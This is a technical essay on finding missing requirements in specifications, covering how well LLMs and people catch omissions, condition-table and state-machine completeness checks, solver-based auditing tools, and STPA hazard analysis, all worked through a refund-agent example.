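An auditor without such records might ask a model to supply the list from its own knowledge. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much worse at listing what belongs in a set than at judging one candidate at a time. In one task, GPT-5.1 received 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Without reasoning, its F1 was 0.93 when it judged the words individually and 0.67 when it listed the matching ones.

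They then tested models as reviewers, giving each one answer keys and asking what to remove and what to add. Some keys were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some lacked two correct words. On a task about synonyms, open-weight models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the planted additions but only 10% and 15% of the planted omissions. A model with 72 billion parameters caught 38% of the omissions, but it suggested more than five unnecessary additions for each correct key.

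GPT-5.1 seemed to do better, until the researchers looked at what it did to correct keys.

| | Letter rules | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Planted additions caught | 94% | 86% |
| Correct keys from which it removed something | 64% | 65% |
| Planted omissions caught | 64% | 57% |
| Correct keys to which it added something | 54% | 84% |

Chen and colleagues subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. On the letter rules, the difference is 30 points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance. On synonyms, the difference for omissions is minus 27 points. The subtraction is too harsh, because a model that adds some word to a correct key would not necessarily have guessed the right word for an incomplete one. Still, someone who received these reviews would have little way to tell a real omission from a spurious one.

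The paper also gives a logical argument that applies to people as much as to models. Suppose a reviewer can ask the shop whether it needs any particular rule and always gets a correct answer. The reviewer asks about late returns, timeouts and split claims, then stops. A shop that also needs protection against account takeover and one that doesn't could have given the same answers. The reviewer therefore can't certify that the list is complete without asking about every possible rule or having independent evidence, such as the true number of requirements. Reviewers can still find omissions, but an answer of "nothing is missing" is little proof that the list is complete.

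A review in which people only challenge what is written will make a draft more precise without making it more complete. Each round of criticism that removes bad rules raises precision but leaves recall unchanged, and recall falls if a reviewer wrongly removes a good rule. In one deployed system with this kind of review, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions in the answer keys by about ten to one across 43,227 scored items. This is weak evidence that the review caused the imbalance, because the deployment had no control group and a model identified its errors.

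Having a model check its own repeated attempts did not help either. Chen and colleagues asked for the same list ten times, combined the answers and had the model judge each one. The combined list included at most 55% of the correct answers, and the filtered list was no better overall than a single attempt.

Reasoning solved the problem when a definite rule determined what belonged. It raised GPT-5.1's F1 for listing words to 0.98, matching its performance at judging single words, presumably because it could check the candidates one by one. When the task was to write test suites from descriptions of programs, reasoning didn't help GPT-5.1, though Claude Opus 4.8 improved considerably. A reviewer with room to reason should therefore find gaps in internal completeness, such as the two uncovered combinations in the refund draft, but external completeness has no finite set of candidates to check.

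### A benchmark of requirements review

In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) had ten models review 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. Three evaluators had agreed on which requirements violated which quality criteria. Each model received the project description and a definition of every criterion, and reviewed the requirements 100 times.

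Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, typically missed 67% of the faults and raised false alarms on 11% of the sound items. GPT-5 missed fewer, 53%, but had 24% false alarms. (The paper's abstract combines GPT-5's detection rate of 47% with Claude's false-alarm rate, so it describes a reviewer better than either.)

When Claude checked requirements for completeness, its median miss rate was 50% (mean 59%) and its median false-alarm rate was 9%. It did worse on two other criteria, never detecting an unnecessary requirement and missing about 90% of those that misrepresented the original need. Its miss rate for completeness ranged from 0 to 100% between runs of the same model with the same prompt. That range is less surprising if only two of the 13 requirements were incomplete, as seems likely from the figures, because each run could then miss only none, one or both.

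The criterion covers incomplete requirements, not missing ones, so a specification with no rule for late returns could pass. Shefa and colleagues therefore measured how well models detect missing details in a rule they are given. Detecting that a whole rule is missing is probably harder.

### Human reviewers

People miss omissions too, but perhaps not more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of factual errors. In two other studies they cite, reviewers did better on easier tasks. Clinicians with the source document beside them found 50% of omissions, and radiologists looking for words missing from reports found between 42% and 92%. The tasks differ too much to rank people against models, but a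 physician's approval of a draft is weak evidence that it is complete.

The way reviewers read a draft affects how many faults they find. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 graduate students inspect two requirements documents in teams of three. Some read as they liked, some used a general checklist, and some followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions. The students with procedures found the most faults, and those with checklists did no better than those who read as they liked.

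A general checklist can still ask open questions, so this need not conflict with the success of closed checks in clinical notes. A reviewer asked "Are the functions sufficient?" has nothing specific to look for, but one asked "What happens if the payment tool does not reply?" can check whether the draft covers that case.

Perspective-based reading gives each reviewer a role, such as user, developer or tester, and a task to do using the document. A tester, for instance, writes test cases. In the refund draft, a tester writing one for a jacket returned on day 45 would find no rule that gives the expected result. Basili, Green and colleagues (1996), in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, compared the technique with the methods that professional developers at NASA usually used. Wherever the difference was statistically significant, perspective-based reading did better,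 though it helped more with general documents than with NASA's own. Both experiments counted faults of all kinds, so they don't show how much either technique helps with omissions. Roles also don't supply knowledge, so a tester who has never heard of account takeover won't write a test for it.

### Anchoring on the draft

A fluent draft may also narrow what reviewers think of. Someone who has just read five rules about orders, amounts and customer data may keep thinking about those topics and never consider who is using the system.

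The closest evidence on anchoring comes from design. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues asked 60 people to come up with visual designs after seeing an example. Those who used an AI image generator stayed closer to the example and produced fewer and less varied ideas than those without it. Reviewing requirements is a different task, so the study makes anchoring plausible in an audit but doesn't show how large it would be.

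As a simple precaution against anchoring, reviewers can write their own list of requirements from the client's request before they open the draft. The clinical pipeline similarly lists the facts without access to the note. The reviewers can then turn each entry into a closed check. If several reviewers work separately, the overlap between their lists also helps estimate how much they have all missed. A team could test whether anchoring matters for its own drafts by having half of the reviewers read the draft first and comparing how many valid requirements each half adds.

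## Checking rules with condition tables and state machines

An auditor finds the refund draft's missing late-return rule by checking every combination of the conditions already in the draft. Software engineers have used tables to check internal completeness this way since the 1960s, and a program can do the checking.

### Two conditions for a table of rules

A condition table lists conditions and what the system should do when each one holds. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, require the conditions *c*₁ to *c*ₙ to pass two tests:

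coverage: *c*₁ ∨ *c*₂ ∨ … ∨ *c*ₙ = true

disjointness: *c*ᵢ ∧ *c*ⱼ = false, for every two different conditions

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Coverage requires at least one condition to hold in every situation. If it fails, a case is missing. Disjointness requires that no two conditions hold together. If it fails, the table can give two answers.

In the refund draft, let *V* mean that the agent has verified the order, *W* that the return is within 30 days, and *S* that the amount is at most $100. With ¬ for "not", the first three rules have these conditions:

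- *c*₁ = *V* ∧ *W* ∧ *S* (pay)
- *c*₂ = *V* ∧ *W* ∧ ¬*S* (pass to a human)
- *c*₃ = ¬*V* (ask for the order number and pay nothing)

The rules pass the disjointness test, because *c*₁ and *c*₂ disagree about the amount and *c*₃ disagrees with both about verification. They fail the coverage test. Joining *c*₁ and *c*₂ with "or" gives *V* ∧ *W*, and adding *c*₃ gives *W* ∨ ¬*V*, which is false when the order is verified and the return is late. The same gap shows up as two empty cells out of eight:

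| | Up to $100 | Over $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, within 30 days | Pay (rule 1) | Pass to a human (rule 2) |
| Verified, later | no rule | no rule |
| Not verified, within 30 days | Ask for the number (rule 3) | Ask for the number (rule 3) |
| Not verified, later | Ask for the number (rule 3) | Ask for the number (rule 3) |

The auditor can now ask the shop what should happen to a late return on a verified order, and whether the amount matters. The check would also catch a gap at a boundary. If the draft had one rule for amounts under $100 and another for amounts over $100, no rule would cover a refund of exactly $100.

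The table can't reveal the double payment because it has no condition for whether the shop has already refunded the customer. Adding one would double the table to sixteen cells, but Rule 1 would fill the cell for a repeated claim with "pay", since it applies to any verified, timely claim of up to $100. Someone would have to read the filled cells, not just look for empty ones, to notice that the agent would pay twice. The new condition also needs a third value for payment timeouts, after which the agent can't tell whether the refund has gone out.

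Reading every cell soon becomes impractical. Each yes-or-no condition doubles the table, so ten of them give 1,024 cells.

### Seventeen missing cases in an aircraft specification

The US Naval Research Laboratory built Software Cost Reduction (SCR), a method for writing requirements, around tables of this kind. One of its teaching examples is a system that adds coolant to a nuclear reactor when the water pressure is too low, unless an operator has overridden it. The row for low pressure should switch the coolant on if there is no override and off if there is one. If the writer puts "override" in both columns by mistake, the row fails both tests, because it requires the coolant to be both on and off when there is an override and no longer requires coolant when there is no override and the reactor needs it.

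Heitmeyer and colleagues ran an automated checker on the specification of the flight software for the Navy's A-7 aircraft. The specification had 36 condition tables with 98 rows in total. The checker reported 19 errors. Seventeen were real, and all of those were missing cases. In nine of them, a variable had three possible values and the table covered only two. Three came from a revision that had increased the number of steering phases from three to four without updating every table. The two false alarms involved combined settings of two input devices, which the tool had too little information to interpret.

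Two teams had carefully reviewed the document before publication, one of computer scientists and one of engineers who maintained the software. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that the reviewers could miss so many gaps because an overlap between two conditions is visible in the table, but spotting a missing case requires knowing every value a variable can take. The A-7 document gave those values elsewhere or not at all. The checker tested all the condition tables in 30 seconds. *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) reports that manual inspection of similar tables for the shutdown system of Canada's Darlington nuclear plant cost millions of dollars.

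SCR also has event tables, where a gap can't appear because an event with no entry changes nothing by definition. This saves writing, since most events leave most variables unchanged, but an event that the writer forgot looks the same as one that should have no effect.

A catch-all rule in a draft does the same. If the refund draft ended with "in all other cases, pass the request to a human", it would pass the coverage test and nobody would ask the shop about late returns. The catch-all may be a good rule, but an auditor should run the check without it first to see which cases it decides.

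Engineers still use these checks. Simulink, a tool for designing control systems, supports tables of if-then requirements. *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* describes how to check these tables with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once.

### A rule for every input in every state

A condition table treats each decision separately, but the right action often depends on what has already happened. A state machine can represent this. It has a set of states, and an input moves it from one state to another along a transition. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991), in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, used such a model to define criteria for finding errors in requirements. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control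 Systems*, reports that the list began with 26 criteria and grew to nearly 60. Three of them make a system robust to unexpected inputs:

1. Every state has a transition for every possible input.
2. In every state, the conditions on the transitions out of it cover all cases.
3. Every state has a transition for when no input arrives within a given time.

After the refund agent sends a payment, it waits for confirmation, a state that the draft doesn't mention. The third criterion matches the item in Jaffe and colleagues' checklist that exposes the missing timeout rule. The first criterion leads the auditor to ask what else could arrive during the wait. The customer might send the same claim again, or the confirmation might arrive after the agent has stopped waiting.

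Other criteria on the checklist could lead to the remaining omissions. One is whether the software uses all the data its sensors provide, because unused data often indicate a missing function. Suppose the agent's account tool reports when the customer last changed the payout account, and no rule uses that date. An auditor who asks what the date is for might think of account takeover. Another criterion is that each input has a maximum arrival rate. For the refund agent, this means a limit on how many claims one customer can make, which could lead the auditor to think of split claims. These connections are easier to make when one already knows the omissions, so they show what the criteria can suggest, not what a typical auditor would find.

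Engineers have applied the criteria to radar systems and the Japanese module of a planned space station, and medical-device inspectors have also used them. Leveson writes that tests on American and Japanese spacecraft supported the usefulness of the criteria. Users told the researchers that the criteria were very good at finding important flaws but hard to apply as a checklist. This feedback is weaker evidence than the count of errors in the A-7 specification.

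Mats Heimdahl and Leveson also helped develop a language for state machines and used it to specify TCAS II, which warns airline pilots of possible collisions. They built a tool to check that every possible input has a stated response and that no input can lead to two different states. Heitmeyer and colleagues report that the tool found errors in the TCAS II specification that an extensive manual review had missed. Such tools can also report gaps that could never occur. If a checker treats "at most $100" and "over $100" as unrelated, it will report a missing case in which neither is true. Too many of these reports make the real gaps hard to find.

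Leveson warns that the robustness criteria don't guarantee that a specification includes every assumption about the environment. A table with no empty cells may discourage people from looking further. She cites experiments in which people who received an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people who received none. In one experiment with diagrams of possible faults, both experts and novices failed to consider what the diagram left out.

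### Translating prose for a solver

Most drafts are in prose, so someone must translate them before a solver can check them. If a language model does the translation, it may fill a gap in the text without telling anyone. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, present a system, VERIMED, that catches some of these decisions. They tested it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned most of the requirements into formulas of the form

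*P* ⇒ *Q*

which means "if *P*, then *Q*". In one example, *P* is that the machine is giving a bolus (a single large dose of fluid) and has infused more than 400 mL, and *Q* is that an alarm is on.

To find ambiguities, VERIMED has the model translate each requirement five times independently. The solver then looks for a situation that one translation allows and another forbids. It found such conflicts for 12 of the 64 requirements. For example, the text set one threshold for detecting air at flow rates of 0 to 200 mL per minute and another for 200 to 400, and the translations treated a rate of exactly 200 differently.

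VERIMED gives the model these disputed situations and has it reword the requirement until all five translations agree, which worked in all 12 cases. But the new wording may still be wrong, because the original text didn't specify which threshold applies at 200 and the model chose one. A user can review the final wording, but it would be safer to ask the people responsible about the disputed situation before rewording anything. Repeated translation also can't reveal a guess the model makes every time. If all five translations of the refund draft sent late returns to a human, the solver would find no disagreement.

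Hall and Eiers run four other checks on the translated rules. The solver tests whether all the rules can hold together, whether each rule's condition can ever occur, whether each rule can be broken, and whether the other rules already imply it. None of these checks tests for missing cases. The if-then form hides them, because *P* ⇒ *Q* is true whenever *P* is false. When a verified return is late, none of the first three refund rules applies, so all three are true whatever the agent does.

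An auditor could use the solver to look for a situation in which no rule's condition holds. This would work for refund requests, since each one needs a decision, but it would work badly for alarm rules, because in most situations no alarm should sound.

Hall and Eiers showed in one experiment that a specification can be consistent and still contain faults. They put a fault, such as a changed limit, into each of the 64 requirements in turn. One fault reversed the machine's required response to dialysis fluid that was too cold, which was to disconnect the patient and raise an alarm. All 64 faulty specifications were still consistent. VERIMED detected 63 of the faults, but only by comparing the faulty requirement with the original, which an auditor of a new draft doesn't have.

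The check for redundant rules could even create an omission. One requirement was for the conductivity of the dialysis fluid to stay between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. Another required the machine to divert the fluid away from the filter if conductivity left that range. The solver flagged the second as redundant because it assumed the first always held, so conductivity could never leave the range. In Zave and Jackson's terms, it treated a requirement as domain knowledge. If an engineer deleted the "redundant" rule, the machine would have no response when conductivity did leave the range. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason to review a rule, not as proof that it is unnecessary.

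All the formulas also have to use a fixed list of 85 variables, so the solver can't check anything outside that list. The one fault that VERIMED missed made no difference that those variables could express. The refund table has the same limitation, because none of its columns can record an earlier payment.

To test the translations, Hall and Eiers had the model turn the formulas back into prose and then into formulas again. For the hemodialysis machine, every new formula was equivalent to the old one. For an infusion pump with 144 requirements, nine were not equivalent at first, and a common fault was a lost "else" branch, which covers what happens when a condition doesn't hold. The comparison reveals a branch lost in the second translation into formulas, but not one lost in the first, because both formulas then lack it. An auditor can reduce this risk by requiring the model to put the supporting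 rule's number in each table cell and to leave the cell empty if there is no such rule. A person can then check the numbers against the draft.

### Missing transitions in 5G standards

Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, avoid translating the whole document. Their system, SPECLENS, looks for gaps in the standards for 5G mobile networks, which define the format of messages formally but describe in prose how equipment should handle them. A message can therefore be valid without having a rule for how to respond to it. For a state *s* and a message *m* that can arrive in it, let Δ(*s*, *m*) be the set of next states the standard allows. Then

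- |Δ(*s*, *m*)| = 1 means that the case is well specified,
- |Δ(*s*, *m*)| = 0 is a gap, with no rule for the case, and
- |Δ(*s*, *m*)| ≥ 2 is a fork, where the text allows incompatible readings.

One gap is that the standard has no rule for a command to end some of a device's data sessions when one of those sessions is no longer active. Of two independent implementations, OpenAirInterface ignores the inactive session and ends the others, while srsRAN rejects the command and disconnects the device completely.

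SPECLENS gathers the text of one procedure and the clauses it refers to, then asks a model narrow questions about it. Some questions cover a single step, such as whether a message applies in a given state and what should result, while others cover several steps, such as which of two events comes first and whether a reply must eventually arrive. For each possible gap or ambiguity, the model proposes two to four behaviors that the text would permit and extracts the small part of the state machine needed to compare them. An ordinary program then checks whether the behaviors differ in any way that matters and drops the finding if they don't. The search stops when two runs in a row yield at least 80% duplicates.

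SPECLENS, using the small model GPT-5.4-mini, reported 197 findings across 36 procedures. Code review or agreement between two experts supported 185 of them. In tests that also drew on findings from two other models, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN behaved differently in 60 cases. Of the 145 findings that both experts accepted from the text alone, 105 were forks (vague rules) and 40 were gaps (absent rules). In 95 of the 145, the text did not specify the outcome of a step, such as the system's next state or its reply. A drafter could prevent many of these by stating the result of every action.

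Dang and colleagues also gave whole specifications to two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which could write scripts and choose their own approach. Of the models' 530 findings, 244 (46%) were genuine. Another 185 reported intentional flexibility in the standard as a fault. For example, one model reported that a rule for prioritizing traffic was missing, even though it quoted the clause that leaves this choice to the operator. In a check on four procedures, Opus 5 fully recovered only 14 of 36 SPECLENS findings.

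From this, Dang and colleagues conclude that more powerful models don't uncover more underspecification. That conclusion has weaker support than the finding that narrow questions improve precision. The stronger models produced more genuine findings in total, but there were two of them and they read whole specifications, so the totals aren't comparable. The check on four procedures also used SPECLENS's findings as the reference list, so it couldn't count anything Opus 5 found that SPECLENS had missed.

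Nobody knows the recall of either approach, because there is no complete list of the gaps in these standards. Recall may be low for a single model. When Dang and colleagues ran SPECLENS with three models, all three found the same gap only 5% to 17% of the time, depending on how closely the findings had to match. Combining results from several models would therefore find more gaps than using one.

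### Contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is harder to turn into a table or a state machine, because its rules depend on exceptions, examples and the difference between "may", "should" and "must". Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, keep the rules in prose and use a model in place of the solver. Their system, VERISPEC, looks for failures of disjointness. Two rules contradict each other if

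∃*s*: *P*₁(*s*) ∧ *P*₂(*s*), and no response satisfies both *Q*₁(*s*) and *Q*₂(*s*)

where ∃*s* means "there is a situation *s*". Both rules must have the same level of authority, since the Model Spec already settles conflicts between levels, and nothing else in the document may resolve the conflict.

Xie and colleagues first needed a list of the rules. OpenAI had marked 279 passages with short codes, which it also uses to organize its test prompts. The researchers used a coding agent to look for rules without a code and added 126, for a total of 405. Those 126 rules may have had no tests of their own, even if OpenAI had tests for every code.

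Comparing every pair of rules would take more than 80,000 checks, so VERISPEC sorts the rules into 32 groups by topic and authority. Claude Opus 5 then examines each group five times. To report a contradiction, it must describe a specific situation, explain why both rules apply, and show that the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict. It reported 13 contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five.

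In one case, a developer's program needs only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out the false premise. In another case, a user asks the model to add comments to some code and reply with only the code, but the code has a syntax error. The model must either make a change the user didn't ask for or return code that won't run. Xie and colleagues reported all five cases to OpenAI, which has begun to discuss them internally.

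Most of the improvement came from the strict conditions for a report. When the researchers gave Opus 5 the same groups and just asked for contradictions, it reported 221, of which three were real. When they gave it the whole document in a single prompt, it reported 16, none of which were real. In most of the false reports, the model had overlooked an exception or example elsewhere in the text. An auditor who uses a model to look for omissions could similarly require each report to include a specific situation and evidence that no other rule covers it.

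VERISPEC doesn't look for omissions, but a contradiction can reveal one. The translation case, for example, shows that the Model Spec needs a rule for which instruction takes priority. Missing cases are harder to find than contradictions in this kind of document, because one situation is enough to prove that two rules conflict, while a coverage check needs a list of every situation that could arise. The refund table has eight situations, but a general-purpose assistant can face any conversation a user might start. Even the refund agent's list is incomplete if the table leaves out a relevant condition. A hazard analysis can find some of the conditions missing from the draft by working backward from harms such as a double payment.

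## Hazard analysis with STPA

An analyst using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for requirements by listing the outcomes that people would find unacceptable, then working out which commands could cause them and in what circumstances. The analyst doesn't need the draft to do this, so can find requirements that the draft doesn't hint at. Leveson, who also worked on the criteria for state machines, has developed the method since 2004. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to carry it out.

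### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older hazard analyses mostly examine how the parts of a system can fail. Leveson and Thomas argue that many accidents happen even though every part meets its requirements. In one of their examples, the software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. But the sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, so the software shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface. Engineers knew that this would produce false signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. Leveson and Thomas suggest that nobody thought it necessary, because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The software engineers had decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor.

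In a less serious case, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device worked as intended, so it disabled cars parked on moving ferries in Washington state, and tow trucks had to remove the cars.

STPA treats such accidents as problems of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organization, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. Harm can follow when a command doesn't suit the actual state of the process, even if nothing has broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists missing design requirements, flawed assumptions and human confusion among the causes that the method can help anticipate.

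### Losses, hazards and the control structure

An STPA has four steps. In the first, the people with a stake in the system name the losses they want to prevent. These can be losses of anything they value, such as lives, money, reputation or private data. The analyst then identifies the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Designers can control a hazard, though they may be unable to control the loss. For example, a release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard, but whether anyone dies also depends on the wind.

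Suppose the shop with the refund agent names three losses: the shop loses money, a customer loses money, and a customer's private data get out. The analyst might derive five hazards from them:

- H1: The shop has paid more than it owes on a return.
- H2: A customer's refund has gone to someone else.
- H3: The shop owes a refund and has not paid it.
- H4: A customer has received more than $100 without human review.
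- H5: Someone has seen another customer's data.

The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint on the whole system. H1 becomes "the shop must not pay more than it owes on a return".

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom. Commands, which STPA calls control actions, point down, and feedback points up. For the refund agent, the shop's staff are at the top, where they set the policy and decide on large refunds. The agent is below them and sends payments to the payment service, which moves the money and returns a confirmation. Customers send requests and order numbers, which count as information because customers have no authority over the agent.

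The diagram alone can expose a fault, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose a safe command. Each controller has a control algorithm, which is how it chooses commands, and a process model, which is what it assumes is true. The refund agent's control algorithm includes the five rules in the draft. Its process model might include "nobody has paid this claim yet".

### Unsafe control actions for "issue refund"

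The third step takes each control action and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. It can be unsafe in four ways:

1. The controller doesn't give the command.
2. The controller gives the command.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or continues too long.

The context is essential because nobody would build a command that was always unsafe. In Leveson and Thomas's main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes must engage on landing and must not engage during a normal takeoff. They also warn that the context has to be the actual state of the world, as in the unsafe control action "The controller brakes during takeoff." Adding "because it mistakes takeoff for landing" would mix in a cause, which belongs in the fourth step.

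The analyst then turns each unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller, and an auditor looks for a rule in the draft that enforces it. This is a yes-or-no check, and the auditor should ask for the rule's number. The table applies the four ways a control action can be unsafe to the action "issue refund".

| Way | Context that makes it unsafe | Constraint on the agent | Rule in the draft |
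|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The claim is valid, on time and for at most $100 (H3) | Pay | Rule 1 |
| Given | The agent has not verified the order (H1) | Do not pay | Rule 3 |
| Given | The amount is over $100 and no human has approved it (H4) | Do not pay | Rule 2 |
| Given | The return is too late for the shop to accept (H1) | Do not pay | None |
| Given | An earlier payment for the same claim has gone through (H1) | Do not pay again | None |
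| Given | The amount differs from what the shop owes (H1, H3) | Pay what the shop owes | Rule 1, loosely |
| Too early | The customer has not seen the amount and might have corrected it (H3) | State the amount first | Rule 5 |
| Too early | The item has not reached the shop (H1) | Wait for the item | None |
| Too late | A valid claim has waited for weeks (H3) | Pay within a set time | None |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply to a single payment | – | – |

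Duration matters only for commands that last for a while, such as braking. If the shop refunded a subscription in monthly installments, the agent could stop before the last one or continue after it, and the bottom row would need an entry.

Four constraints have no rule. Two correspond to known omissions, the late return and the double payment. The other two, on waiting for the item and on paying within a set time, are not among the shop's nine requirements. The auditor has to ask whether the shop wants to add them, since it might be happy to pay before the item arrives. Rule 1 also leaves open how the agent should calculate the amount, for instance whether to include the delivery charge.

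Rule 4, on other customers' data, doesn't appear in the table because it concerns what the agent writes to customers. The analyst would reach it by considering how the action "send message" could lead to H5 in each of the same four ways.

### Tracing a double payment

The fourth step identifies loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. Leveson and Thomas have the analyst work backward from the action to check whether the controller failed, its control algorithm was flawed, another controller gave it an unsafe command, or its process model did not match reality. If the process model was wrong, the feedback may have been false, misread, late, lost or never part of the design.

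For a second payment on the same claim, the scenario could run as follows:

1. A customer returns a $40 item on day 12, and the agent sends a payment of $40.
2. The payment service moves the money and sends a confirmation.
3. The confirmation gets lost, and the payment tool reports a timeout.
4. The agent has no confirmation, so it treats the refund as unpaid.
5. Rule 1 still applies, because the order is verified, the return is on time and the amount is under $100. The agent pays again.
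6. The customer now has $80, which is H1.

The payment service paid as instructed, the tool reported the timeout accurately, and the agent followed its rules. The only thing that went wrong was a lost message, which happens occasionally on any network.

The constraint is that the agent must not issue a refund if an earlier payment for the same claim has gone through. None of the draft's five rules mentions an earlier payment, so the draft lacks this requirement.

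The agent can't obey the constraint as it stands, because after a timeout it doesn't know whether the money has moved. The scenario identifies this missing information, which leads to a rule the agent can follow. After a timeout, the agent must look up the first payment before sending another, and pass the request to a human if the lookup fails. The scenario also provides a test, in which the tester makes the tool time out after the money has moved and checks that the customer receives exactly one payment.

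Working through the scenario also helps avoid a bad fix. A rule that the agent must never retry after a timeout would prevent double payments, but if the first payment didn't go through, the customer would get nothing (H3). Leveson and Thomas describe this common flaw, in which a controller assumes that its previous command worked. The tester therefore needs a second case in which the tool times out before any money moves. The customer should again receive exactly one payment.

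Some loss scenarios contain no unsafe command. The analyst looks for these scenarios by following the command from the controller to the process and asking what could block or change it on the way. For example, the agent might send the right amount at the right time, but the payment service might send it to a card account that the customer has closed. The draft would then need a rule for a payment that bounces.

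### Split claims and account takeover

The late return and the double payment follow fairly directly from the steps. Whether an analyst finds the other two omissions depends on earlier choices.

Whether the analyst finds the omission about split claims depends on the wording of H4. The hazard is that a customer has *received* more than $100 without review, so the analyst can ask when a small payment would cause it. One case is when the customer's earlier claims on the same goods bring the total over $100. The draft has no rule for the resulting constraint. If the analyst had instead written "the agent has made a payment of more than $100 without review", three payments of $80 would never lead to the hazard, and the omission would stay hidden. An analyst who took the hazard from rule 2 would probably choose this narrower wording, since rule 2 is about a single amount. It is safer to ask the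 shop what the limit is meant to prevent.

Whether the analysis finds account takeover depends on how the analyst draws the people in the control structure. If there is a single box labeled "customer", the analyst has assumed that the person in the chat bought the goods. With separate boxes for the account holder and the person in the chat, the analyst can derive a new unsafe control action from H2, in which the agent issues a refund when the two are different people. In the loss scenario, the agent accepts a thief's valid order number as proof of identity. As with the timeout, the agent can't observe the true state, so the rule has to rely on a sign such as a recently changed payout account.

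Leveson and Thomas offer another way an analyst could come to consider the thief. To cover security, they tell analysts to ask how an adversary could fake, block or alter each piece of feedback. The order number is an obvious piece of feedback to ask about. However, they present this step as optional, so an analyst who thinks of refunds as accounting may never ask.

Hindsight helps here too, since both choices are easier to get right when the omission is already known.

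### Fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP

Three older methods are common alternatives to STPA. A fault tree starts from one harmful event and works backward through the combinations of events, joined by "and" and "or", that could cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part of the system can fail and works forward to the effects. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team uses prompts such as "more", "less" and "none" to examine how a system could deviate from its design.

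Each of these methods could find the double payment. An FMEA of the payment tool would probably list "no reply" as a way to fail, and a HAZOP team would find the same failure by applying the guide word "none" to the confirmation. A fault tree would include it if someone had chosen "the customer receives two payments" as the harmful event. Split claims are harder for FMEA to find, because no part fails when the agent pays three valid claims of $80.

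### Students and nine lists of requirements

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analyzed three systems (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system) and used a different method for each. The groups had two hours of training in each method, then up to two hours to produce a common list of software safety requirements.

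| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |

The column that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call recall is the number of requirements from each method divided by the total from all three, not by the size of an independent reference list. The three shares add up to 100%, so either no two methods found the same requirement or, more likely, nobody removed the duplicates. The column therefore measures only how long each list was. Missing a requirement that the other two groups also missed would not lower a group's share, and neither would including a wrong one, since Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did not measure precision. The share of types covered is better evidence, because a group could not raise it by repeating itself. By that measure, STPA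 was only slightly ahead of FMEA.

The STPA lists had about 36% more entries than the FMEA lists and took 23% longer to produce. The STPA groups used nearly all of the two hours allowed, so the limit may have cut some of them short. There were only nine lists, three for each method, so one good or bad group could change the result considerably.

### What STPA missed on a car

Leveson and Thomas claim more in the Handbook than the student experiment can support. They write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, with far fewer resources. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) points out that most such comparisons came from people involved in developing STPA, and it reports a new one. One of the researchers had already applied STPA to a system that warns drivers of a collision and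 brakes if they don't react. Another, who had not seen the results, then applied FMEA to the same system using the same documents.

STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. Eleven of the STPA hazards had a counterpart on the FMEA list and eleven did not. (The paper's text gives nine, but its mapping of the two lists shows eleven.) Eight hazards appeared only on the FMEA list. Combined, the lists contain 30 different hazards, of which STPA covered 22 (73%) and FMEA covered 19 (63%). Both percentages would be lower if both analysts missed some of the same hazards.

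Some of the eight that STPA missed were serious. In two, the car fails to switch from automatic to manual braking or back. Both tied for the highest risk score in the FMEA. In another, an attacker poses as one of the sensors. The remaining five included faulty radar or camera readings and poor operating system performance.

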